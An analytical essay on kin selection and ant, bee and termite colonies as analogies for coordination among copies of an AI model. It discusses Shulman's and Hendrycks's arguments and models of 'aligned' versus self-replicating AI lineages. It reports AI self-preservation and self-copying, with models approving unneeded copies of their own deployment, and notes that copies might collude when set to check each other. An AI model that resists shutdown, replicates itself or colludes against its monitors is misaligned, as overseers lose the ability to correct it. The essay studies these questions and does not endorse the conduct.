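# Eusocial insects and kin selection as analogies for coordinated AI copies

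## Insect colonies, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Colonies of ants, bees and termites are the best-studied groups of close relatives that act together. Copies of one AI model share the same learned parameters, so some people, including Carl Shulman in his paper on superorganisms, have looked to these insects to predict whether many copies would act as a unit. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts a biological rule about helping relatives to autonomous machines. It replaces reproduction with task completion, and shared genes with a measure based on tasks and goals.

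### The colony and its workers

Eusocial insects live in colonies where generations overlap, members share the care of the brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae), and some members reproduce while others mostly do not. In a typical ant or bee colony, a queen lays most or all of the eggs. Her daughters, the workers, forage, build, clean, guard the nest and feed the brood. In certain seasons the colony also raises males and young queens, which mate and start the next generation of colonies. Male ants, bees and wasps do no colony work. Termite colonies differ in having a king alongside the queen and workers of both sexes.

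Members of an insect colony can coordinate very precisely. *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) describes a stingless bee queen approaching an empty wax cell in a crowd of workers. One worker after another regurgitates food into the cell until it is full, the queen lays a single egg on top, and the workers fold the wax collar over to close it. Colonies of the leafcutter ant *Atta* grow to millions of workers, who farm fungus in underground chambers large enough for a person to stand in. Each colony has one queen and dies when she does.

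Sterile worker insects are hard to explain by natural selection. Selection spreads gene variants whose carriers leave more offspring, so a variant that makes its carrier give up breeding ought to disappear. The problem troubled Darwin, who suspected that selection in these insects acted on the family, but he had no theory of genes to develop the idea.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton supplied the missing argument in 1964. A gene can spread through its carrier's own offspring, and it can also spread through the offspring of the carrier's relatives, who are likelier than strangers to have copies of it. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much likelier than a random member of the population another individual is to carry the same gene copies as the actor. It is 0 for a stranger and 1 for a clone. Hamilton's rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

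*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number of additional offspring the recipient gains. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Kin selection is natural selection acting through effects on relatives who share genes.

For colonies a longer version is handier, because a potential worker chooses between two kinds of young, siblings and offspring. Helping then spreads when

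*r*(siblings) × *b* > *r*(offspring) × *c*

where *b* now counts the extra siblings that exist only because of the help. Take a young female of a species with ordinary two-parent inheritance. She could leave home and raise four offspring, or stay and help her mother. Offspring and full siblings both have a relatedness of 0.5 to her. Leaving is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If staying adds five full siblings, it is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and a gene for staying spreads. Had her mother taken a new mate, the extra young would be half-siblings at 0.25, and she would have to add more than eight of them to come out ahead. With unrelated young no number is large enough.

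Hamilton's rule does not explain how one insect can add more siblings than it could have raised offspring. Strassmann and Queller describe two ways. In "fortress defense", found in termites that live inside the wood they eat, a daughter who stays avoids the dangerous journey to a new site and helps protect a nest that already contains food. "Life insurance" applies to wasps, bees and ants, whose helpless young starve if the adult feeding them dies on a foraging trip. Suppose each adult has an even chance of surviving until her young are independent. A mother and daughter who nest apart will then raise an average of one brood between them. If they share a nest, and a lone survivor can feed both broods, the broods die only if both adults do, which happens one time in four, so the average rises to 1.5 broods. By staying, the daughter gives up an average of half a brood of her own and adds an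 average of one brood of siblings.

### Haplodiploidy and multiple mating

Ants, bees and wasps have an unusual system of sex determination called haplodiploidy. Fertilised eggs become females, which have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, while unfertilised eggs become males, which have a single copy from the mother. This changes the relatedness values and lets unmated workers produce sons.

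A worker's relatedness to a given relative is the probability that the relative also inherited a gene copy picked at random in the worker. The values here apply when the worker's mother, the queen, mated with one male.

- **Full sister.** Half the time the copy came from the father. He had only one copy to give, so every daughter has it, and this route contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Half the time it came from the queen, who passed one of her two copies to each daughter, so the sister has it with probability one half. That adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.75.
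- **Brother.** He has no father, so the first route contributes nothing and only the 0.25 through the queen remains.
- **Own son.** He receives one of the worker's two copies, which gives 0.5.
- **Sister's son.** The sister has the copy with probability 0.75 and passes it on half the time, which gives 0.375.

If the queen mates with *k* males who father equal shares of her daughters, the route through the queen still contributes 0.25 to the relatedness between sisters. The route through the father contributes 0.5 only if two workers have the same father, which happens with probability 1/*k*. Average relatedness among sisters is therefore 0.25 + 0.5/*k*. A worker's relatedness to her brothers remains 0.25 however often the queen mates.

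| Queen's mates (*k*) | Average sister | Brother | Own son | Average sister's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Very many | about 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 0.125 |

When a queen mates with more than two males, her workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons, the reverse of what happens when she mates with only one. This reversal underlies worker policing, in which workers destroy eggs laid by other workers.

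Hamilton's famous idea that haplodiploidy explains eusociality is mostly wrong. He noticed that a haplodiploid female is more closely related to her full sisters (0.75) than to her daughters (0.5), so she would seem to do better by raising sisters. This might have explained why eusociality arose so often in ants, bees and wasps, and why their workers are all female. But workers also raise brothers, to whom they are related by only 0.25. For an equal mixture of sisters and brothers, the average is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, the same as for offspring. Most haplodiploid species also never became social, while termites, which have ordinary inheritance, did. Strassmann and Queller's explanation is that solitary female wasps and bees already built nests, caught prey and fed their young, so the behaviours needed to care for brood already existed, but only in females.

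### Why clones agree and families do not

Biologists say that two colony members have a conflict of interest when selection on genes in one favours a different outcome from selection on genes in the other. The term doesn't imply feelings or intentions. Suppose nestmates A and B have relatedness *r* to each other, and some act costs A *c* offspring and gives B *b* offspring. Selection on genes in A favours the act if *rb* > *c*. Selection on genes in B favours it if *b* > *rc*, because B's gain counts in full and A's loss is weighted by *r*. The two conflict when the ratio *c*/*b* falls between *r* and 1/*r*. For *r* = 0.5 that range runs from 0.5 to 2, and for *r* = 0.75 from 0.75 to about 1.33. At *r* = 1 both conditions become *b* > *c*, so there is no conflict. At any lower value conflict is possible, but only over acts whose ratio falls inside the range.

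Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, uses this contrast to separate bodies from colonies. A many-celled body starts as a clone, so a cell loses nothing genetically by staying sterile, whichever other cell forms eggs or sperm. The body still faces trade-offs, such as the one between growth and reproduction, but the same balance benefits every cell's genes, at least until mutations make the cells differ.

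A colony starts as a family, and Bourke considers three choices facing a young female in one. The first is whether to help or leave. This creates no conflict, because she and each of her sisters are as related to their siblings as to their own offspring, 0.5 on average. The second is whether to develop as a worker or as a new queen. If she becomes a worker, a sister may become a queen in her place, and she gets nieces and nephews (relatedness 0.25 or 0.375, depending on the sex-determination system) instead of offspring (0.5), so she would do better as the queen. The third is whether to keep the ability to mate and take over the nest later. Doing so would replace siblings with offspring, which are equally related to her, but the old queen would get grandoffspring instead of offspring, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. Even the simplest family, with one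 mother and one father, therefore has two sources of conflict that a clone lacks.

Bourke calls these *potential* conflicts, and many never become *actual* ones. A larva cannot make itself a queen if the adults control how much food it gets. Workers whose mother mated several times could in principle favour full sisters over half-sisters when raising queens, but they cannot tell the two apart well enough. A colony may therefore be peaceful because its members have the same interests, or because they have different interests but cannot act on them.

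Sex ratios give some of the best evidence that the conflicts within colonies are real. With a singly mated queen, workers are three times as closely related to sisters as to brothers (0.75 against 0.25), so selection on workers favours a 3:1 investment in young queens over males. The queen is equally related to sons and daughters, so selection on her favours 1:1. When she has mated several times, the workers' bias towards sisters shrinks. Strassmann and Queller report a test in the ant *Formica exsecta*, where some queens mate once and others several times. Both kinds of queen laid the same proportion of male eggs, but workers in the colonies of singly mated queens killed many of the male larvae. This wastes the colony's food and labour, and is hard to explain if only the colony as a whole has interests.

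### The monogamy hypothesis

Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, developed the monogamy hypothesis, notably in his 2009 paper *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*. It holds that permanent worker castes arose only where a female paired with one male for life. Termite kings stay with their queens, while ant, bee and wasp queens mate only at the start of adult life. If the queen has only one mate, all the young she produces during her life are full siblings. A daughter's average relatedness to her siblings then equals her relatedness to her own offspring, at 0.5, and Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*. Even a small advantage to helping is enough if it persists over many generations. With two mates in a haplodiploid species, average relatedness to siblings drops to 0.375, and a helper has to add more than 1.33 siblings for each offspring given up.

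Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, used data on 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants to test whether eusociality evolved under monogamy. They mapped each species' mating habits onto an evolutionary tree and inferred the probable habits of its ancestors. Single mating was the inferred ancestral state in all eight independent origins of eusociality for which they had data. Queens with more than two effective mates (a count that adjusts for unequal shares of paternity) appeared only in groups whose workers could no longer mate and take over as the main breeder.

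The first result is weaker than it looks. Olejarz and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, object that single mating would be expected at the root of every eusocial branch if most of the ancestral species were singly mated anyway. The same method would show that haplodiploidy preceded all eight origins of eusociality. Hughes and colleagues could not tell whether single mating came before eusociality or arose with it. The second result holds up better because it concerns when multiple mating evolved, and the order matches what kin selection predicts.

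In the model of *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (2025), eusociality can evolve without monogamy, under double or even triple mating, if colonies grow fast enough. With the growth rate measured in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*, however, it evolves only under single mating. In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) rejected another model, in which mothers who underfeed their daughters can produce altruistic workers at lower relatedness, arguing that its conditions have not occurred in nature. Bourke accepts that equal relatedness to siblings and offspring matters but thinks it may be an incomplete explanation, because in small early colonies, where queens die often, a worker might gain by keeping her chance to inherit the nest. Something else would then have had to remove that option.

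The factors that maintain worker altruism today can differ from those that started it. Once workers have lost the ability to mate, they cannot found their own colonies, and relatedness can fall a long way without the colony breaking up. Honeybee queens, for example, now mate with many males, which lowers relatedness among their workers. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, conclude that monogamy promotes sterility controlled by the worker's own genes, should have no effect on sterility imposed by the queen, and inhibits policing by other workers. So if hardly any worker breeds in a colony of half-sisters today, relatedness may still have been important when worker altruism began, and high relatedness at the start does not show that relatedness holds the same colony together now.

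### Colonies as superorganisms

A superorganism is a group whose members are so integrated that the group behaves like one organism. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler applied the word to insect colonies in 1911, thinking of their division into queens and workers. Later writers extended it to any group for which selection between groups outweighs selection within the group.

Strassmann and Queller define an organism as a unit whose parts nearly all seem built for the survival and reproduction of the whole. A flock of birds doesn't fit this definition, since its members compete for food and hide behind one another from predators, but a honeybee colony fits it well. Its bees coordinate foraging through behaviors that would each be of little use alone. Foragers returning from rich flowers dance more and so recruit more followers. When the colony needs nectar, idle nectar-processing bees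 crowd near the entrance and unload foragers quickly, which prompts the foragers to dance even harder.

But a colony is a *divided* organism, whose parts move separately and differ genetically. It also has far fewer specialised types than a body of comparable size. Social insects almost never have as many as five castes, while many small animals have ten or more cell types. Strassmann and Queller attribute this partly to mobility, since workers can carry food and information to wherever they are needed. The larger difference is that some conflict remains within the colony. Strassmann and Queller suggest that the lack of a spare queen in *Atta*, an apparent design flaw, may persist because spare queens would compete. Helanterä (2016), in *An Organismal Perspective on the Evolution of Insect Societies*, likewise judges colonies by how far their members' fitness interests coincide, not by physical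 connection.

When, then, is it correct to treat a colony as one agent pursuing one goal? Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, give conditions. Their model has many colonies, each with one breeding queen and a fixed number of sterile workers. Only queens pass on genes, so selection changes the average value of any heritable trait by

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *p*)

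where *w* is a colony's expected reproductive success and *p* is the genetic value of its queen. There is no term for selection inside the colony. Twyman and Gardner then describe each colony as an agent choosing the form and behaviour that maximise *w*, and prove that the two descriptions match. If every colony is already doing as well as possible, for example, no new variant can spread, and if all fall equally short, some variant can.

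The match holds whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both together control what the colony does. If workers have any control, they must be at least slightly related to the queen, because otherwise she cannot pass on the genes behind their helping. The proof requires completely sterile workers and a single breeding queen. If workers lay eggs or a second queen breeds, selection also acts within the colony and the proof fails. Few real colonies meet these conditions, and biologists have described a full reproductive monopoly by one queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. The model leaves out sex, and therefore conflict over sex ratios. Bourke's view that the queen and workers of a sexual family have separate inclusive fitnesses to maximise, rather than a single shared one, remains the better description of most species.

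### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness as a scientific tool in *The evolution of eusociality*, published in *Nature*. Woodford (2019) writes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the paper was especially polarising because Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters. By then Wilson had argued for some years that eusociality arises from the direct benefits of living in a group, and that relatedness is a consequence of eusociality.

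An older argument about kin selection and group selection underlies this. Group selection is the part of natural selection that works through differences between groups. Biologists can divide the same evolutionary change into a share within groups and a share between them, or into effects on an individual's own reproduction and effects on its relatives' reproduction. The two methods give the same answer on many problems. Much of the disagreement is about which method is more general and which identifies the real causes.

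Nowak and Allen (2015) restate the main points of the 2010 article in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*. They argue that inclusive fitness does not exist as a definite quantity for most evolutionary processes, and that ordinary mathematical models of evolution explain social behaviour without it. They also argue that eusociality can begin with a mutation that makes some offspring stay at the nest, and that its success depends on birth and death rates. The 2010 article also described workers as "robots" built by the queen, with the colony as the only level of selection.

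A reply signed by 137 biologists, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), appeared the next year. It argued that inclusive fitness theory is part of standard natural selection theory and gives identical predictions, that it does not need the restrictive assumptions Nowak and his co-authors ascribed to it, and that it has been productive. In studies of sex ratios, the theory has explained up to 96% of the variation across species and 66% within species, compared with an average of 5.4% for studies in ecology and evolution. The signatories agreed that haplodiploidy may have had little to do with the origin of eusociality, and added that biologists already knew this.

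In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) kept the modelling method of the 2010 article but changed its assumptions. Helpers in the original simple model were genetically identical to their mothers, so it could not show what happens at lower relatedness. Liao and colleagues let some offspring move between nests before deciding whether to help. As relatedness fell, helping had to bring larger benefits before it could evolve, and at zero relatedness even a thousandfold rise in the queen's birth rate was not enough. When they moved the decision from the offspring's genes to the mother's, eusociality evolved much more easily, which reflects the expected conflict between mother and offspring. The two versions agreed only at *r* = 1.

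Nowak and Allen answered that egg-swapping and migration on this scale do not occur in nature. They also denied having claimed that relatedness never matters. They argued that thousands of solitary species have the same relatedness between mother and offspring, yet few became eusocial, so relatedness cannot explain which ones did. Queller, Rong and Liao replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015) that this follows from Hamilton's rule itself, because when relatedness is constant, the rule's other terms determine the outcome. Little seems left to dispute on that point, but Woodford found no definitive consensus as of 2019 on the mathematical standing of inclusive fitness.

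Much of what biologists say about conflict in colonies holds whichever side is right. They have observed workers laying eggs, eating eggs, killing male larvae and sometimes killing queens. The relatedness values are calculated from how genes are inherited. Both sides, including Nowak and Allen, accept that selection can favour different behaviour depending on whether a gene acts in queens or in workers. The agreement at *r* = 1 appears in both Liao and colleagues' equations and Hamilton's rule.

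The dispute does affect the explanations. Saying that workers in one species police more *because* their relatedness is lower, or that each colony member acts as if to maximise its own inclusive fitness, relies on the theory that Nowak and his co-authors reject. The sex-ratio evidence makes it reasonable to rely on that theory for insects, but it does not justify predictions from relatedness alone. The critics have a point here, and Hamilton's rule supports it, because two populations with identical relatedness can still differ in whether cooperation evolves if the costs and benefits differ.

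## The argument that AI copies would act like a colony

One early argument that copied minds would behave like an insect colony concerned brain emulations, hypothetical software models detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressure would push emulations into groups whose members are each ready to die for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms based only on their members' willingness to sacrifice themselves, whereas biologists look at how integrated a group is. Like copies of an emulation, copies of an AI model start from the same saved file, but an emulation would also inherit one person's memories, attachments and opinions about death.

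### Shulman's argument

Shulman starts from shared motives, since every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same loyalties. The emulation's owner could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect the software directly, and then make any number of copies of a version that proved trustworthy.

The copies must also accept deletion and replacement, because most of the economic gain comes from this. People work far better at some times than at others. An owner could save an emulation when it is most alert, run a new copy of that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterward to free the hardware for the next. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and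 delete the rest.

A copy might agree to be deleted and replaced with last night's copy if it believed, like the philosopher Derek Parfit, that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. To such a copy, this might be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman admits that the question covers only a person's later selves, not "copy-siblings" that run at the same time. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about one another. If A makes B and C and values them equally, A's wishes are best served when B and C value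 each other equally too.

Copies with different experiences might come to want different things. To prevent this, the owner resets them, deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved state, so their motives have little time to drift.

Because copying is cheap, competition drives wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. A lineage that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the others for computing power, and emulations that insist on their own survival can no longer afford to run. A country could ban the practice, but Shulman expects economies of emulations to double in size in perhaps weeks, so that country would soon fall behind any that allowed it.

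He gives the example of a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the self-concerned individuals attacked, each would face a 90% chance of death. The threat of retaliation would deter the superorganisms much less, because they would see the loss as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, and could restore their numbers on new hardware built with the spoils.

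Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a "singleton", a single system of global governance, controlled the evolutionary pressures. Superorganisms would also make a singleton easier to create, because copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman had used, replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. His main objection is that shared values don't ensure coordinated action. Many other factors affect coordination, and "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Two rescue teams may both want to save as many people as possible and still search the same building.

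Hanson also doubts that values can easily be kept constant. In his reading, Shulman seems to treat values as a small file that every part of a large system can use. In a large mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, and parts that adapt to different local conditions may also develop different values. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He points out that evolution and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as a team or a firm, but much less across a nation or the world.

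Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has all their skills. An owner who keeps resetting to short-lived copies of a single version therefore loses much of this learning. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist in that task. Evolution has already fitted human minds to loyal teams, so breeding copies for even more loyalty could reduce something else, such as mental agility.

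Finally, Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. This requires some acceptance of death, but probably much less than devotion to a superorganism. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other emulations, so extending those rights to dealings between copies of the same emulation would take little extra effort.

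In a note added to the post, he concedes that where all the workers in some range of jobs are copies of one intensely trained emulation, they will find it easier to agree on values and will coordinate a bit better. He sees no reason for that to extend to much larger scales.

### Which steps survive

The claim that copies would start with the same motives is well supported, and it applies directly to AI because every instance of a model runs on the same parameters. The claim that copies would accept deletion is much weaker. Shulman shows that some minds might accept it and that owners would prefer such minds, but being a copy doesn't itself make a mind accept deletion.

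In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, with no preferences or intentions in the training text. They then asked the models whether they approved of a maintainer's proposal to shut down their current deployment, delete its parameters and hand its work to an identical deployment elsewhere. The original models approved in 47% of the answers that reached a decision. Approval was 74% after training to identify with their parameters and 11% after training to identify with the one running process. These were forced choices about hypothetical cases, with a single training run for each version, so they may not predict what a model would do with real control over its deployment. They do show that a model can either approve or reject being replaced by an identical copy, depending on what it was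 trained to identify with.

Resetting works, but copies lose what they have learned, as Hanson describes. Developers can recover some of that learning by giving instances a shared store of notes. But the essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* points out that if a model doesn't learn during use, such a store becomes the main or only place where its knowledge, plans and goals can change. Shared notes that help copies learn can therefore also let their goals drift.

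Merging looks easier for AI models than Hanson expected for emulations, because developers already combine models by averaging their parameters. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) analyses this practice as a form of sexual reproduction. But the merged model may not keep every specialist's skills, so Hanson's objection is weaker but still stands.

Competition therefore favours self-sacrificing lineages only if their gains exceed the costs of testing, resetting and lost specialisation, and if contracts can't deliver the same gains more cheaply. For ordinary work, Hanson's alternative seems at least as plausible as Shulman's view. Self-sacrifice is harder to replace with a contract in the war example, because the outcome depends on what the members are willing to risk. But the example works only if the copies accept deletion. If each copy values its own continuation,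 a population of identical copies has as much reason to fear 90% losses as any other population.

### Kinship between AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies kin selection to AI more directly. He considers the hope that evolution might make AIs altruistic, as it did ants, and argues that kin selection would instead work against humans. AIs "will have far more kinship with one another than with us", he writes, so kin selection would tend to make them "nepotistic toward one another".

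Hendrycks states the condition backwards when he writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, requires the ratio of cost to benefit, *c*/*b*, to be less than relatedness, *r*. Suppose helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient four, a ratio of 0.25. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a full sibling (*r* = 0.5) but not a stranger (*r* = 0). Hendrycks's wording gives the opposite result in both cases. Reading his ratio as benefit over cost doesn't fix the error, because that ratio must exceed 1/*r*, not *r*. The mistake appears to be only in the wording, since his conclusion that the condition fails between humans and AIs follows from the correct rule.

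A more serious problem with the word "kinship" is that relatedness is relative to a population, so it is not the same as overall similarity. Copies of one model are close relatives in a population that contains many other models, but rival companies' models aren't kin just because they are all unlike humans. If they compete for the same chips and customers, they are more like neighbouring ant colonies. Kin selection could at most favour loyalty within a model family, which is narrower than the solidarity among AIs that Hendrycks describes.

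Hao and Ho's untrained models showed little sign of nepotism, even towards copies. They approved replacement by an unrelated model slightly more often (58%) than by an identical one (47%). But they approved making an unneeded extra copy of their own deployment in 15% of answers, and never approved doing so for an unrelated deployment.

### Model families that fail together

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats a model family as a biological lineage. The individual is an AI instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and an instance's offspring are the instances it finances for the next cycle. Offspring inherit a policy, which is the probability *f* that an instance takes an "aligned" action. An aligned action serves humans but reduces the instance's own replication. Otherwise, the instance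 puts everything into replication.

Members of a lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so one fault can hit them all at once. After such a shock they need someone to restore them, and people may prefer to restore instances that have been useful. Serving humans then works like insurance. With perfectly accurate human judgement and no rewards between shocks, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

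*p* log(*h*<sub>A</sub> + *f h*<sub>H</sub>) + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

where *p* is the chance of a shock in each generation, *c* is the cost of the aligned action and *m* is the number of offspring in a normal generation. *h*<sub>H</sub> and *h*<sub>A</sub> measure how much restoration comes from humans and from the lineage itself. A larger *f* improves recovery after shocks but slows growth between them. If the lineage cannot restore itself at all, the best value of *f* is *p*/*c*, or 1 if that is smaller. With shocks in 5% of generations and a cost of 10%, half of the instances should serve humans. A lineage in which none did would disappear at the first shock.

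This result assumes that instances choose independently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all members of a lineage take the same action in each generation. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none, except in an exact tie. The table applies their formulas to the same 5% and 10%.

| Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Aligned share, independent instances | Aligned share, coordinated instances |
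|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Lo and Zhao conclude that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain. In this example, coordinated lineages do abandon alignment earlier than independent ones, at a ratio of about 0.16 instead of 0.53, but below that ratio they serve humans more than independent lineages do. Coordination makes the outcome more extreme, in a direction that depends on how much the lineage relies on people.

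The model helps separate common fate from common purpose. Instances on the same servers can all fail together while each is doing something different. The model doesn't predict whether copies will act as a unit, because independence and coordination are both assumptions.

Lo and Zhao also derive a condition that looks like Hamilton's rule. Full alignment wins if *rB* ≥ *c*, where *B* is the reward that humans give between shocks. But *r* here is the chance that people reward an aligned instance minus the chance that they reward a self-directed one. It measures how accurately people reward good behaviour, not how similar the copies are.

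### Building relatedness into agents

Two groups of engineers have built Hamilton's rule into artificial agents. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each learning agent a "genotype", a short string of numbers. The similarity *h* between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus *h* times its partner's payoff.

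In their first experiment, each of 64 agents had a different string of six genes with two variants each, which covered every possible string. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, so a selfish player always does better by defecting. Agents knew which opponent they faced but not its genotype. They learned to cooperate with opponents for which *c*/*b* < *h*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the reward left out the partner's payoff, they all defected, even when playing against themselves.

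In a second experiment, agents had to treat every opponent alike, but they lived in eight communities, and all agents within a community had the same genotype. Cooperation was more common when few links connected the communities, because most partners were relatives. Some cooperation also appeared without the inclusive reward.

Cooperating changes an agent's reward by *hb* − *c*, so Hamilton's rule is already in the reward, and the match with the rule shows that simple learners can find it. The genotypes affect behaviour only through this reward. For later work in a video-game world, Rosseau and colleagues suggest running all the agents on one neural network and telling it which genotype it is acting for. Agents in that design could have identical parameters but a relatedness of zero.

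The controller in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* departs further from biology. It steers simulated robots that push each other away when they come too close. Each robot may move only in ways that set back its own progress by no more than they benefit its neighbours, with each benefit weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is the importance of the neighbour's task divided by the importance of the robot's own, so it can exceed 1. If a red robot's task matters ten times as much as a blue robot's, the blue robot's relatedness to the red one is 10, and the red robot's relatedness to the blue one is 0.1.

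In one simulation, two robots with equal priority had to swap places, and the rule got them past a deadlock that would otherwise have stopped both. When one robot had a lower priority, it backed away from its own goal to let the other through. In a run with eight robots, one had a priority of a million, another a thousand and the rest one, and the others moved so as not to hinder the top-ranked robot. The paper also proves that if every robot follows the rule, and any two robots that interact affect each other, movement away from some goals is offset by movement towards others once each is weighted by importance. A designer imposes the rule, the robots don't evolve, and the result doesn't depend on how alike they are.

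### What would stand in for genes and selection

A model's parameters are the obvious counterpart of a gene. Both are information that copies pass on and that produces different behaviour in different circumstances. A honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker depending on how the adults feed it, and the same model can write code or criticise it depending on the prompt. Lo and Zhao instead treat the policy as what is inherited, which suits a lineage whose parameters change at every retraining.

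For an AI, reproduction could mean starting another instance or training a successor. Neither is much like insect reproduction, because people usually decide when it happens and an instance gives up no offspring by doing useful work. The reproductive cost *c* in Hamilton's rule therefore has no natural value for a single instance, though it may have one for a model family that competes for computing power.

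If a model's parameters count as its genes, the relatedness between two copies would be 1, at least in a population that also contains other models. Relatedness matters in insects because kin selection has already shaped their behaviour. An AI model has no history of kin selection unless something in its training supplied one.

The nearest substitute for kin selection is shared reward. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes one model that plays red, blue and green in a game, where training adjusts each colour's moves using only that colour's score. The parameters are the same throughout, yet nothing directly encourages red's moves to help green. Two companies' models, with different parameters, could also take turns in a conversation and receive a single joint reward. If training rewards instances for a joint result, cooperation may become a habit. A comment on *The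 Pando Problem*, another essay on AI individuality, suggests that such instances might go on acting as parts of one larger agent even after someone assigns them to check each other.

Selection is the least settled part of the analogy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that the evolution of AI is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. Engineers choose which variants to keep, make large changes deliberately and borrow improvements from rival systems, which mixes their lines of descent. Breeders can also select for docility as well as aggression. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in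 which selection arises from an open environment. They are more alarmed than Boudry and Friederich about where AI is heading, partly because AI could inherit improvements acquired during use instead of relying on random mutations.

In the breeding scenario, copies cooperate if developers reward cooperation. The ecosystem scenario is the only one in which kin selection would act on AI much as it does on insects.

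### Identical copies with opposed goals

Suppose an operator starts two copies of one model and tells each to finish its own report. Each report needs eight hours of computing time, but only ten are available for both. Because the copies have identical parameters, both are disposed to complete *my* task, but "my" refers to a different report in each.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
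| A gets eight hours | 1 | 0 |
| B gets eight hours | 0 | 1 |

The copies rank the two outcomes in opposite order, and making them more alike would not help because they are already identical. If the instruction had been to finish as many of the two reports as possible, both copies would value the outcomes equally and have no reason to compete.

Survival works the same way. When an operator must shut down one of two copies, their goals conflict if each has the goal that *I* keep running, but not if each has the goal that some copy with these parameters keeps running. Philosophers call terms like "I" and "my" indexical, because what they refer to depends on who uses them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that if an agent's goals are indexical, its copies count as separate agents whose success or failure need not matter to it. The paper also cites shutdown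 experiments that suggest at least some models do extend self-interested concern to their copies.

Hao and Ho asked their models whether an identical deployment in a separate environment was them. The original models said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. Versions trained to identify with their parameters said yes in 70%, and versions trained to identify with a single running process never did. The relatedness between the model and its copy, measured by shared parameters, was 1 in every case.

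## Honeybees: workers that destroy each other's eggs

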